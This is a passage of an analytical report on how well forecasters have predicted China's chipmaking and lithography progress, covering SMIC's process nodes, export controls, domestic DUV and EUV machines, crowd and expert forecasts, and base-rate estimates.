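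STEEL Team and colleagues think that SMIC can still make its transistors smaller without EUV. The next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. It would probably take longer and cost more than the step to N+3, because at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning and the margin for error would shrink. A later process could reach 164 million by moving power wiring to the back of the chip. These are estimates of what is technically possible, and SMIC hasn't announced dates for either process.

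Huawei has published a more ambitious roadmap, which reaches 295 million in 2031 by stacking layers of transistors. This figure counts the transistors in every layer within the same footprint. By that method, one 2026 AMD processor would already have 460 million, so comparing Huawei's target with the density of a single-layer chip greatly overstates Huawei's progress.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

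The argument that export controls slowed China rests mainly on 5 nm chips. ASML had been ready to ship EUV machines, and SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European laboratories. Without the machines, SMIC went from two generations behind in 2019 to three in late 2026. Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes, performs about as well as the best Android phone processors of three years earlier. In one standard test, Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt than the Kirin's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Asia Financial's *Huawei's China-Made 7nm Chip 'Years Behind US', Raimondo Says* reported that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, called SMIC's 7 nm chip years behind American ones and proof that the restrictions worked.

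People who believe that the controls spurred China cite customers and money. Before 2019, SMIC lacked a large customer that needed its newest process. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only one for TSMC's first EUV process. The controls sent Huawei to SMIC, where Patel and colleagues compared its role to Apple's at TSMC.

Chinese companies also began to buy local equipment. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time for two years to remove American suppliers, and by one academic's estimate, domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. The government also increased its funding, and in 2023 it planned another fund of $40 billion. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) cites industry observers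 who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whatever Washington does next.

The 7 nm phone chip is weak evidence for either side, because SMIC started developing the process almost three years before the October 2022 rules and kept receiving chipmaking machines afterwards. SMIC's N+3 process is a better test, although its development may also have begun before the rules took effect.

SMIC's earlier record gives a rough estimate of the delay. TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020. If SMIC had kept its usual lag of about four years, it would have followed in 2024, the year it was aiming for. By late 2026 it was about two years late. Some of this delay might have happened without the controls, because 5 nm is harder than 14 nm and SMIC had often been slow to use technology it had bought legally. But TSMC needed EUV machines for its 5 nm process and SMIC could not buy them, so the controls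 are probably the main cause.

Although the controls delayed China's chips, they may also have sped up its progress in equipment by giving Chinese toolmakers captive customers. That progress could eventually make up for the lost years, but only if Chinese companies can also replace foreign lithography machines.

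## Forecasts of China's own lithography machines, 2002 to 2026

China has tried to build its own advanced lithography machines since 2002. It moved beyond test versions of an immersion machine only in 2026, and its EUV prototype has yet to produce a working chip. The official target dates were long before 2026, and recent forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Much of this spread exists because forecasters were predicting different milestones. A country can easily take ten years to get from its first immersion machine to steady production of 7 nm chips on such machines.

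### SMEE and its 28 nm machine

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was the key company for most of this period. It started in 2002 explicitly to make DUV machines in China, and the 863 Program, a state technology plan, contracted it to build a dry one with 193 nm light. SMEE fell well short, according to AI Futures Project, and the government had to start a second lithography programme in 2008.

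| SMEE machine | Light | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| i-line machines | 365 nm | The only type SMEE has sold steadily |
| KrF machine | 248 nm | About $50 million in revenue in the early 2010s, then discontinued for lack of interest |
| SSA600, for 90 nm chips | 193 nm, dry | Prototype in 2011, negligible sales |
| SSA800, for 28 nm chips | 193 nm, immersion | No confirmed delivery |

When the SSA600 prototype appeared, SMIC was already making 65 nm chips on imported machines and had no use for it. Most of SMEE's customers were packaging firms, which connect and enclose finished chips and can work with much coarser patterns. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic machines, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its factory.

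The government aimed for much faster progress. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and to produce immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Sales of the SSA600 were negligible, so China missed the first target almost completely. Even if a handful of machines counts as production, it missed the second by about a year and a half.

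The 28 nm machine was known mainly from statements and rumours. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had achieved it, then promptly deleted the post. Two years later, the science ministry published a contract for an SMEE machine called the SSC800/10, and the "800" in the name set off new rumours that the 28 nm machine was finished. Later reporting suggested that the SSC800/10 was a less advanced KrF machine.

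SMEE moved its packaging business into a new company, AMIES, in 2025 and returned to machines for chip factories. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE showed a new generation of these machines in November 2026 and claimed that more than 90% of their key components came from China. SMEE also said that the machines were moving into volume production. That would be a big change for SMEE, which has struggled to sell anything to chip factories, but its record is a good reason to wait for a chipmaker to confirm the claim.

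By then, other companies had overtaken SMEE. Yuliangsheng, apparently founded in 2022, belongs to the toolmaker SiCarrier. SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine and that mass production might start as early as 2027.

Aishengna, the company that now leads production, was founded in August 2023. It has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders and has absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to The Straits Times. It has no website, and the AI Futures Project's June 2026 survey of Chinese lithography listed only SMEE and Yuliangsheng as major companies. Outside forecasters therefore did not know about the most important company in the field, which Reuters named a month later as the maker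 of the new machines.

### Experts and insiders

Nobody can check the forecast dates in CSET's 2021 survey, because its phrase "internationally competitive" was too vague, but the seven experts' ranking of obstacles has held up better. They considered skilled people the scarcest input, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. In 2025, people inside China's EUV project said that building their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

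Several experts have instead matched China's position to a year in ASML's past. In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which would put it roughly where ASML was between 2009 and 2014. In September 2026 analysts at the bank UBS put China where ASML was in about 2004, or 22 years behind. The two estimates were probably comparing different things, since otherwise the gap would have grown by at least seven years during a two-year period in which China built its first EUV prototype and its first immersion machines for customers. ASML also has reasons to overstate or understate the gap, because a large one reassures its shareholders and a small one supports the argument that export controls are backfiring.

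UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, and thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Comparing China in 2026 with ASML in 2004 roughly supports both forecasts. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and a much more capable one, the NXT:1950i, five years later, which corresponds to 2031 for China. ASML reached EUV production about 15 years after 2004, which corresponds to 2041.

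UBS also pointed to a surge in Chinese patents, especially on light sources, as a sign that the technology was maturing. Patents are weak evidence, since SMEE has filed EUV patents while failing to sell a much simpler machine.

Dylan Patel made the boldest of the recent expert forecasts, predicting that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The DUV prediction is demanding because every important part would have to come from China, but "pre-commercial" is so broad a term that the EUV prediction is almost impossible to get wrong. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so the prototype in Shenzhen may already qualify.

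Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist in Seoul, defined the milestone more carefully. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), he said that China could manage a one-off demonstration of an EUV system but was unlikely to develop one fit for high-volume manufacturing "within the next decade". His forecast therefore ran to 2036, but the headline shortened it to about 2030. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* shortened the UBS forecast in the same way. A Chinese EUV machine that entered production in 2033 would fit both headlines but not the experts' forecasts.

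Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a Chinese EUV prototype that former ASML engineers had built in a guarded laboratory. The report, as reproduced by SemiWiki, notes that people close to the project expect it to produce chips in 2030, two years after the official goal but still years earlier than analysts had expected China to match the West.

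But making a working chip is much easier than matching the West. Researchers made full-size test chips with ASML's demonstration machines by 2008, eleven years before commercial production. China could therefore make a test chip in 2028 or 2030 and still not start commercial production until the late 2030s.

Chinese executives have also been fairly modest. Academics and managers from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC recently proposed three goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030: a secure domestic supply chain at 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm, and a trial run of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. People asking the state for money have little reason to aim low, so their caution deserves some weight.

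### What the crowds expected

Online crowds have forecast Chinese lithography since at least 2022. That March the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the American research organisation RAND, asked whether SMEE would add a new lithography machine to its website before the end of the year. The archived question, *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine*, shows a final forecast of 3% from 60 participants. SMEE listed nothing new, so the Brier score is 0.03², or 0.0009. This is an excellent score, but the final forecast dates from November, when a low number was easy to choose because only two months remained.

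In October 2024 RAND opened two harder questions, which ran until the end of November. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) covered immersion machines produced before 1 January 2026 and capable of high-volume manufacturing. A machine had to process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the rate of ASML's best model at the time. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 1 January 2030. Both questions excluded machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstrations.

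These questions are much better than CSET's. Their throughput thresholds matter because, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out, advanced chipmaking takes more than precision. The crowd gave the immersion machine a 37% chance and the EUV machine 45%.

No Chinese company had a qualifying immersion machine by the end of 2025, when Yuliangsheng's was still under test. The crowd's Brier score on that question is therefore

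(0.37 − 0)² = 0.137

The crowd's score beats the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but it is weak evidence of the crowd's skill. A more sceptical forecaster who said 5% would have scored 0.0025. The sceptic would have given a probability of 95% to what happened and the crowd gave 63%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. A reader who had thought both equally likely to be right would now give the sceptic a 60% chance.

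RAND also told participants in advance that it would not score them, because the people who commissioned the questions cared about a longer period. Forecasters have less reason to do careful research when their forecasts aren't scored, so these numbers may not be the crowd's best work.

The crowd's 45% forecast for EUV is still open but looks too high. ASML took 9 to 11 years to get from its demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 to the NXE:3400B of 2017, which could process 125 wafers an hour. China finished its prototype in early 2025 and would have to make similar progress in five years. That is possible, but it would be about twice as fast as ASML. If China misses the deadline, the crowd will score 0.20.

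The 37 people who answered the Metaculus question *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023) gave an even higher chance, 85%. But a company can market a machine long before anyone uses it in production. ASML delivered a pre-production model to Samsung in 2010, two to four years after its demonstration machines. The same interval would put a Chinese pre-production machine in 2027 to 2029. If selling a pre-production machine counts as marketing it, 85% may be reasonable even if commercial production is more than a decade away.

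### A panel of experts against the crowd

RAND had planned from the start to compare the crowd with its own analysts. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped write the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative in an interview that the results would inform policy proposals on American leadership in AI. In May 2026 RAND published *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, which compares the crowd with an expert workshop that used the Delphi method.

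In a Delphi exercise, experts first give their estimates separately. They see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. This lets them learn from each other without simply following the most senior person. A crowd platform instead combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part.

The panel was slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), and emphasised how little time China had for such a leap. By May 2026 only the first deadline had passed, so this comparison can rest on only one outcome. Since the machine did not appear, the group that gave the lower probability was bound to score better. A panel forecast of 30%, for example, would have scored 0.09 against the crowd's 0.137, but the outcome would have been only 1.1 times as likely under the panel's forecast as under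 the crowd's.

The comparison can't easily separate the effect of the method from the effect of who took part either. If experts in a workshop do better than volunteers on a website, the reason may be their expertise, the rounds of discussion or the time they spent. Testing the Delphi method would require giving similar experts the same questions without the rounds of feedback.

Both groups named similar factors, so the panel's small advantage probably did not come from knowing about an obstacle that the crowd had missed. In the interview that accompanied the questions, Dang had listed the main routes open to China, including research, foreign partnerships, recruitment, reverse engineering and theft. Crowd forecasters who read the interview would naturally have mentioned these routes, so the agreement between the groups is less impressive than it seems.

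RAND recommended collecting forecasts continuously and training forecasters. Continuous collection would help more, because a few dozen resolved questions would provide far more evidence about the two methods than one missed deadline.

### The base-rate calculation

The AI Futures Project and a partner publication, The Substrate, published the most transparent forecast in June 2026. It covers two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

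The forecast uses ASML's history in two ways. The industry-level method takes the time the world needed to bring a technology from first work to commercial use, then adds it to the year China started. The product-level method finds the old ASML machine most like China's best current one, then adds the time ASML took from there.

| Method | Starting point in China | Time it took elsewhere | Result |
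|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry level, early | SMEE founded, 2002 | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | 2002 + 30 = 2032 |
| Immersion, industry level, late | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 27 years | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion, product level, early | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | 2025 + 8 = 2033 |
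| Immersion, product level, late | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 11 years | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV, industry level, early | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | 2015 + 23 = 2038 |
| EUV, industry level, late | Huawei's move into equipment, 2021 | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
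| EUV, product level, early | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | Demonstration machine of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 12 years | 2025 + 12 = 2037 |
| EUV, product level, late | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | Demonstration machine of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 14 years | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The midpoints are 2035 and 2034.5 for immersion, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The AI Futures Project uses them as its medians and concludes that any forecast that puts either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

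Moving the start date by one year moves the industry-level forecasts by one year, and there is no obvious rule for choosing it. The AI Futures Project picked 2021 because Huawei turned to Chinese toolmakers after TSMC stopped supplying it in late 2020. Reuters described the prototype as the culmination of a six-year government effort, which would put the start in 2019 and the forecast at 2042. The start of the world's effort is just as debatable. Researchers in Japan projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and counting from about 1985 would add 12 years to both EUV results.

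For immersion, the method uses SMEE to represent the whole Chinese industry, although the machines that chipmakers are now testing came largely from a newer company, Yuliangsheng. Adding 30 years to Yuliangsheng's founding in 2022 gives 2052, which is plainly too late for a company that had a machine under test in 2025. The industry-level method works only if "starting" meant roughly the same thing for ASML and SMEE, and the AI Futures Project itself warns that it didn't. ASML inherited years of work from Philips, while SMEE started almost from nothing.

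The product-level results depend less on history and more on judging how good a secret machine is. They are probably the better guide, but their ranges are misleadingly narrow. The range of 2037 to 2039 for EUV reflects only doubt about which ASML machine to compare with China's, and it assumes that China will then progress as fast as ASML did. If China were 50% faster, the dates would be 2033 to 2034, and if it needed 50% more time, they would be 2043 to 2046. Nobody has a good estimate of China's speed, since ASML is the only company that has developed a commercial EUV machine.

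### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

Chinese engineers know which approach worked for ASML, so they can skip its trial of xenon as the fuel for the light source and start with tin. ASML's own technology has also helped them a great deal. Hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML's systems, and former employees have joined the Shenzhen project, some under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). About 100 recent graduates at the project take components apart and reassemble them, and earn bonuses when they succeed. Chinese engineers can also study the DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024, about 180 in all.

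Money constrains Chinese toolmakers much less than it constrained ASML. The third phase of China's national chip fund plans to invest $48 billion, with lithography as an explicit target. Chinese suppliers also know that the state wants EUV, whereas ASML's suppliers had to guess whether it would ever be profitable. The AI Futures Project thinks demand for AI chips could eventually require more than 100 domestic machines a year. However, CSET judged that the subsidies available to Chinese toolmakers probably exceeded what such a young industry could use efficiently, so more money may not speed up progress much.

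AI could also help, since EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. The AI Futures Project treats the size of this effect as one of the main uncertainties, because engineers will still have to test mirrors, light sources and resists physically.

Some Chinese researchers are trying to avoid ASML's approach. A group at Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator that packs electrons into very short bunches, and has reportedly received funding for a test site. This would be a shortcut only if the light source were the only remaining obstacle. IBM and NTT had good X-ray sources but gave up on X-ray lithography because of problems with the masks.

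Most of the reasons for slower progress concern suppliers and customers. ASML worked with Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf, which already led the world in their fields, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist the country uses for KrF and 193 nm lithography, and have barely begun research on EUV resists. A chipmaker using a Chinese machine that needs Japanese resist would still depend on Japan's export rules.

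China's lithography machine makers also have weaker customers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel helped pay for EUV and found faults in it on their own production lines. SMIC has less experience, and its low yields at advanced nodes make it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step ruined a wafer. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment make finding such faults even harder.

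The biggest change since 2023 is that export controls have given Chinese chipmakers a reason to cooperate with Chinese toolmakers. CSET had identified the lack of willing customers as one of the toolmakers' main obstacles. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was investing in lithography suppliers and helping to get their machines into factories (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). An analyst at the research firm Bernstein described Huawei's role as project management for thousands of vendors and customers. If this continues, the customer reluctance that caused the SSA600 to fail will matter much less, which is a good reason to expect immersion machines somewhat earlier than the base rates suggest. Chipmakers' cooperation matters less for EUV because China doesn't yet have an EUV machine for them to test.

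### What the machines of 2025 and 2026 have achieved

The table uses the milestones from the start of the report.

| Milestone | Immersion DUV in late 2026 | EUV in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Met | Met |
| Prototype machine | Met by 2025 | Met in early 2025, with a machine that generates EUV light |
| First working chip | Unconfirmed; chipmakers are testing | Not met |
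| Commercial product | Partly met, with about five machines for chipmakers | Not met |
| High-volume manufacturing | Not met | Not met |
| Production without foreign machines or parts | Not met | Not met |

Reports differ on how far along the immersion machines were at the end of July 2026. The Reuters story in The Straits Times said that Aishengna planned to deliver them to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT during the year. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. During fab validation, a chipmaker runs wafers through a machine to test whether it is good enough for production, so even by DIGITIMES's account, high-volume manufacturing had not begun.

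The machines also contain crucial foreign parts. The Financial Times found that the flagship machine, which Yuliangsheng co-developed, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Aishengna's plan for about 20 machines in 2027 may depend on getting more of these lenses and of the Japanese components that have already limited output. Patel's forecast of fully domestic machines by 2030 will therefore come true only if China can make some of the most difficult parts itself.

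Some of the press treated the July news as proof that the sceptics had been wrong. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, contrasted the new machines with the AI Futures Project's forecast, then barely a month old. But that forecast was for large-scale commercial use of machines capable of 7 nm, and its range began in 2032, so the article's title presented the middle of the range as its start. Two days later, the headline of James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, announced a viable 7 nm-capable machine "by 2038", giving only the forecast's latest date.

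The new machines fit the product-level calculation well. It matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines, and ASML shipped the NXT:1950i two years later, so the calculation predicted a comparable Chinese machine in 2027. Tom's Hardware compares Yuliangsheng's machine with the NXT:1950i, which ASML designed for 32 nm-class chips, and expects that going below 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years. If Aishengna's machines are as good as the NXT:1950i, China is about a year ahead of the forecast, and counting again from 2026 moves the forecast for 7 nm from 2033 to 2036 up to 2032 to 2035.

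A comparison with ASML's first immersion machine is less encouraging. ASML delivered it in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and adding 14 years to 2026 gives 2040. The earlier dates seem more plausible because Aishengna is copying a mature design, while ASML was inventing one, but they depend on the machine performing as well as its specifications suggest.

Twenty good machines would matter a great deal to China. Suppose they processed 140 wafers an hour, the threshold in RAND's question, and printed 70% of the time. With the 60 lithography steps per wafer that Patel and colleagues assumed for SMIC's 7 nm process, they could handle

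20 × 140 × 720 × 0.7 / 60 = 23,520 wafers a month

That is slightly more than SMIC's estimated 7 nm capacity in mid-2025. The main doubt is therefore whether the machines can reliably align the repeated exposures accurately enough for 7 nm. Twenty machines that can make only 28 nm chips would relieve a much less serious shortage.

The EUV prototype has progressed less. It fills almost an entire factory floor and uses parts from older ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon equipment. More than a year after its completion, it had not produced a working chip. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography. His confirmation gave no new evidence of the project's progress.

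Forecasting from a single component can be misleading, as with Langdao Silex's 15-watt light source. ASML's sources produced 10 to 15 watts in early 2014, but they were running inside machines that chipmakers already owned, with working mirrors, masks and wafer stages. The Chinese source is a separate prototype made by a separate company. Chipmakers put EUV into production in 2019, and applying the same five-year gap to the Chinese source would put Chinese production in 2031, at least six years earlier than the comparison of whole machines.

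Ahn told Jo that a Korean company, Esol, could make a similar claim because it has built an EUV source for inspection equipment and printed a pattern, but that this means little for commercial chipmaking. He suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that state-funded projects need to show results and attract more money. These motives make China likely to announce an early milestone as soon as it reaches one, though its announcements may still be true. That China has not announced an EUV-printed chip is therefore modest evidence that the Shenzhen machine has not made one.

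## Which methods and indicators were reliable

Predicted dates for new machines and processes were usually too early, while people who doubted that a follower could succeed at all were usually too pessimistic. No method was reliable more than a few years ahead. Several indicators were more reliable than the forecasts, but the most reliable ones tend to appear late.

### The forecasts side by side

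One of the clearest failures was a list of national conditions for building a chip industry. The Korea Development Institute, a public research body, gave it to the Korean government in a confidential report in the early 1980s. According to Shin, the conditions were a population above 100 million, income above $10,000 a head and a home market that bought more than half the output. Japan was the only East Asian country that met them. Samsung led the world in DRAM in 1992, although Korea had been well below the population and income thresholds two years earlier. *A study on the process model of knowledge absorptive capacity* (Ali and Park, 2012) gives Korea's 1990 population as 43 million and its GDP as $6,147 a head.

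The table compares this forecast with the main ones from the seven cases. "Optimistic" means that the forecaster expected too much of the follower or the new technology, or expected it too soon. The Defense Science Board counts as optimistic because it expected too much of Japan.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade commission, 1979 | Officials' judgement | US to lead for the foreseeable future | Japan led open-market sales by 1986 | Pessimistic; wrong within 7 years |
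| Defense Science Board, 1987 | Expert panel | US firms soon competitive only in specialty chips | US led sales again by 1995 | Optimistic about Japan |
| Korea Development Institute, early 1980s | List of conditions | Korea cannot sustain a chip industry | Samsung led DRAM in 1992 | Pessimistic; wrong within about 10 years |
| CIA, 1983 | Analysts' judgement | Korean technology well behind through the 1980s | Samsung close behind in DRAM by 1988 | Pessimistic about DRAM |
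| Dataquest, 1986 | Expert judgement | Korean firms to sell their own chips in the West in the next cycle | Samsung did | None for Samsung |
| Seoul newspaper, 1995 | Probably extrapolation | Korea to pass Japan in DRAM by 1998 | Korea passed Japan in all memory in 1999 | Optimistic by about 1 year |
| Mark Bohr of Intel, 2012 | Rival's judgement | Qualcomm unable to use TSMC's 20 nm process | Qualcomm used it | Pessimistic; wrong within about 2 years |
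| Intel, 2012 | Insiders' roadmap | 10 nm in 2015 | 2019 | Optimistic by 4 years |
| Intel, March 2017 | Insiders' roadmap | 10 nm in late 2017 | 2019 | Optimistic by about 2 years |
| Gordon Moore of Intel, 1997 | Date of need | EUV in 2002 | 2019 | Optimistic by 17 years |
| Industry roadmap (ITRS), 2005 | Insiders' roadmap | EUV in 2013 | 2019 | Optimistic by 6 years |
| EUV sceptics, 2005 | Expert judgement | EUV never profitable | Production in 2019 | Pessimistic; wrong within about 14 years |
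| ASML, 2022 | Insiders' roadmap | High-NA EUV in volume in 2025 | In volume at Intel by September 2026 | Optimistic by under 1 year, if at all |
| US Defense Department, 2002 | Extrapolation | China level in 2008 | Three generations behind in 2026 | Optimistic by at least 18 years |
| iSuppli, 2004 | Expert judgement | China one generation behind by 2007 | One behind TSMC, two behind Intel | None, or optimistic by one generation |
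| Chinese government, 2014 | Official target | 14 nm by 2020 | 2019 | Met about 1 year early |
| Chinese government, 2015 | Official target | 40% self-sufficiency by 2020 | About 10% on the narrow count | Optimistic; a quarter of the target |
| Made in China 2025 roadmap | Official target | Chinese immersion machines before 2025 | About five planned for 2026 | Optimistic by about 1.5 years |
| CSIS, 2022 | Expert judgement | SMIC's advanced factories might slow or stop | Output grew | Pessimistic |
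| Patel and colleagues, 2023 | Engineering analysis | True 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 | Chip in 2025, 13% short on density | Optimistic about density |
| Financial Times, 2024 | Anonymous sources | SMIC 5 nm chips in 2024 | None by late 2026 | Optimistic by at least 2 years |
| RAND crowd, 2024 | Crowd | 37% chance of a high-volume immersion machine before 2026 | None | Brier score 0.137 |
| Phelix Lee, 2023 | Expert judgement | Chinese 5 nm unlikely before 2028 | Not yet due | – |
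| Metaculus, 2025 | Crowd | 80% chance of a Chinese immersion machine in volume use before 2028 | Not yet due | – |
| RAND crowd, 2024 | Crowd | 45% chance of a high-volume EUV machine before 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Made in China 2025 roadmap | Official target | Chinese EUV machines before 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Dylan Patel, 2026 | Expert judgement | Fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 | Not yet due | – |
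| UBS, 2026 | Expert judgement | Immersion machines in volume in 2028 to 2031 | Not yet due | – |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Base rates | EUV at commercial scale in 2037 to 2044 | Not yet due | – |

Of the 22 forecasts that have come due or nearly come due, 12 were too optimistic and 6 were too pessimistic. Eleven of the optimistic forecasts included a date, but the CIA's was the only pessimistic one that did. Most of the other pessimistic forecasts were predictions that something would not happen.

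These numbers do not give a fair error rate. The industry roadmap and the official targets come from regular series, but many of the other forecasts are on record because a reporter or historian found them striking.

### How each method did

Extrapolation worked when the cause of the trend lasted. The Seoul newspaper's forecast looked three years ahead, while Samsung was still investing more than its rivals, and was off by about a year. The Defense Department extrapolated from a jump that China had made by buying modern factories, which China could do only once. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives the general rule that a forecaster has to ask what drove the trend and whether that will change.

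Insiders' dates for their own technology are best read as the earliest plausible dates, since none in the table was later than the actual date. They were most accurate when little remained to be invented, as with high-NA EUV. Forecasts made close to the deadline could still be far off, as Intel's was wrong by about two years only nine months before its target date.

Expert judgement varied the most in reliability. Dataquest and iSuppli did well by looking only a few years ahead and asking who would buy the chips. The CIA assessed a whole country's technology and missed the one product that mattered. Experts also disagree about the size of current gaps. According to Zafar, in *Goldman Sachs*, Goldman Sachs said that China's lithography companies were at least 20 years behind, while ASML's chief executive suggested 10 to 15 years.

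China met the official target that required one company to make one kind of chip on imported machines, but missed the two that required a whole domestic industry. Three targets are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense.

Crowd forecasts have hardly been tested. The RAND crowd's forecast for the immersion machine was 25% on 4 November 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Scored on that day, it would have received 0.0625 instead of 0.137, so the choice of day affects the score more than most differences between methods do.

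The Metaculus crowd also gave a 90% chance that a Chinese factory would use EUV in volume production before 2033, but an imported machine might count. In Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), the median answer of 27 forecasters was November 2027, about a decade before the AI Futures Project's earliest date for commercial scale. Both forecasts could be right, since they concern different milestones. The first useful evidence of how accurate these crowds are should come at the start of 2028, when the immersion question is due to resolve.

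No base-rate forecast of Chinese machines has reached its target date either. The National Research Council describes a more careful way to forecast from past cases, in which at least five experts each list as many similar cases as they can and rate how similar each one is. But EUV has only one completed case.

### How chips compare with other technologies

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. A forecast counted as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, which is a year and a half for a forecast made five years ahead. *Long-Term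 Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by that test, compared with 14% of longer ones.

Ten of the forecasts in the table gave a date for a single event, and those dates have passed. Only China's 14 nm target clearly passes the same test. ASML's date for high-NA and China's target for immersion machines might also pass, depending on what counts as production. One to three successes in ten is no better than the general record, but the sample is too small to show that chip forecasts are worse.

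The cases fit two of the other findings poorly. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but all eleven dated EUV forecasts were too early. Those forecasts concern one technology and shared the same reasoning, so they are closer to one observation than to eleven. Experts also weren't especially good at predicting whether a technology would arrive. In 1997 the American chipmakers' task force ranked three methods above EUV, and none of the three reached high-volume production.

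Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from writings of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. But the standard was easier to meet, because a technology counted if, by 2020, a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. The 2005 industry roadmap's forecast of EUV by 2013 was correct by that standard, because ASML had already shipped machines to customers, but it was six years too early for volume production.

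They also replaced statements such as "possible, if research succeeds" with plain predictions, and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. They call that omission a profound limitation. Such an omission would hide a case like Samsung's, where forecasters mainly erred by expecting too little.

Their forecasts about information technology scored 0.87 and those about physical systems 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar split in forecasts from 1967, where about 80% of those on computers and communications proved right and less than half of the rest did. Albright attributes this to computing's already steady trend of rising performance and falling cost. That trend came largely from better chips, yet chip forecasts often failed. Forecasters could rely on the industry to keep shrinking transistors,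 but they misjudged which machine it would use and which company would succeed first.

### Does a follower need as long as the leader did?

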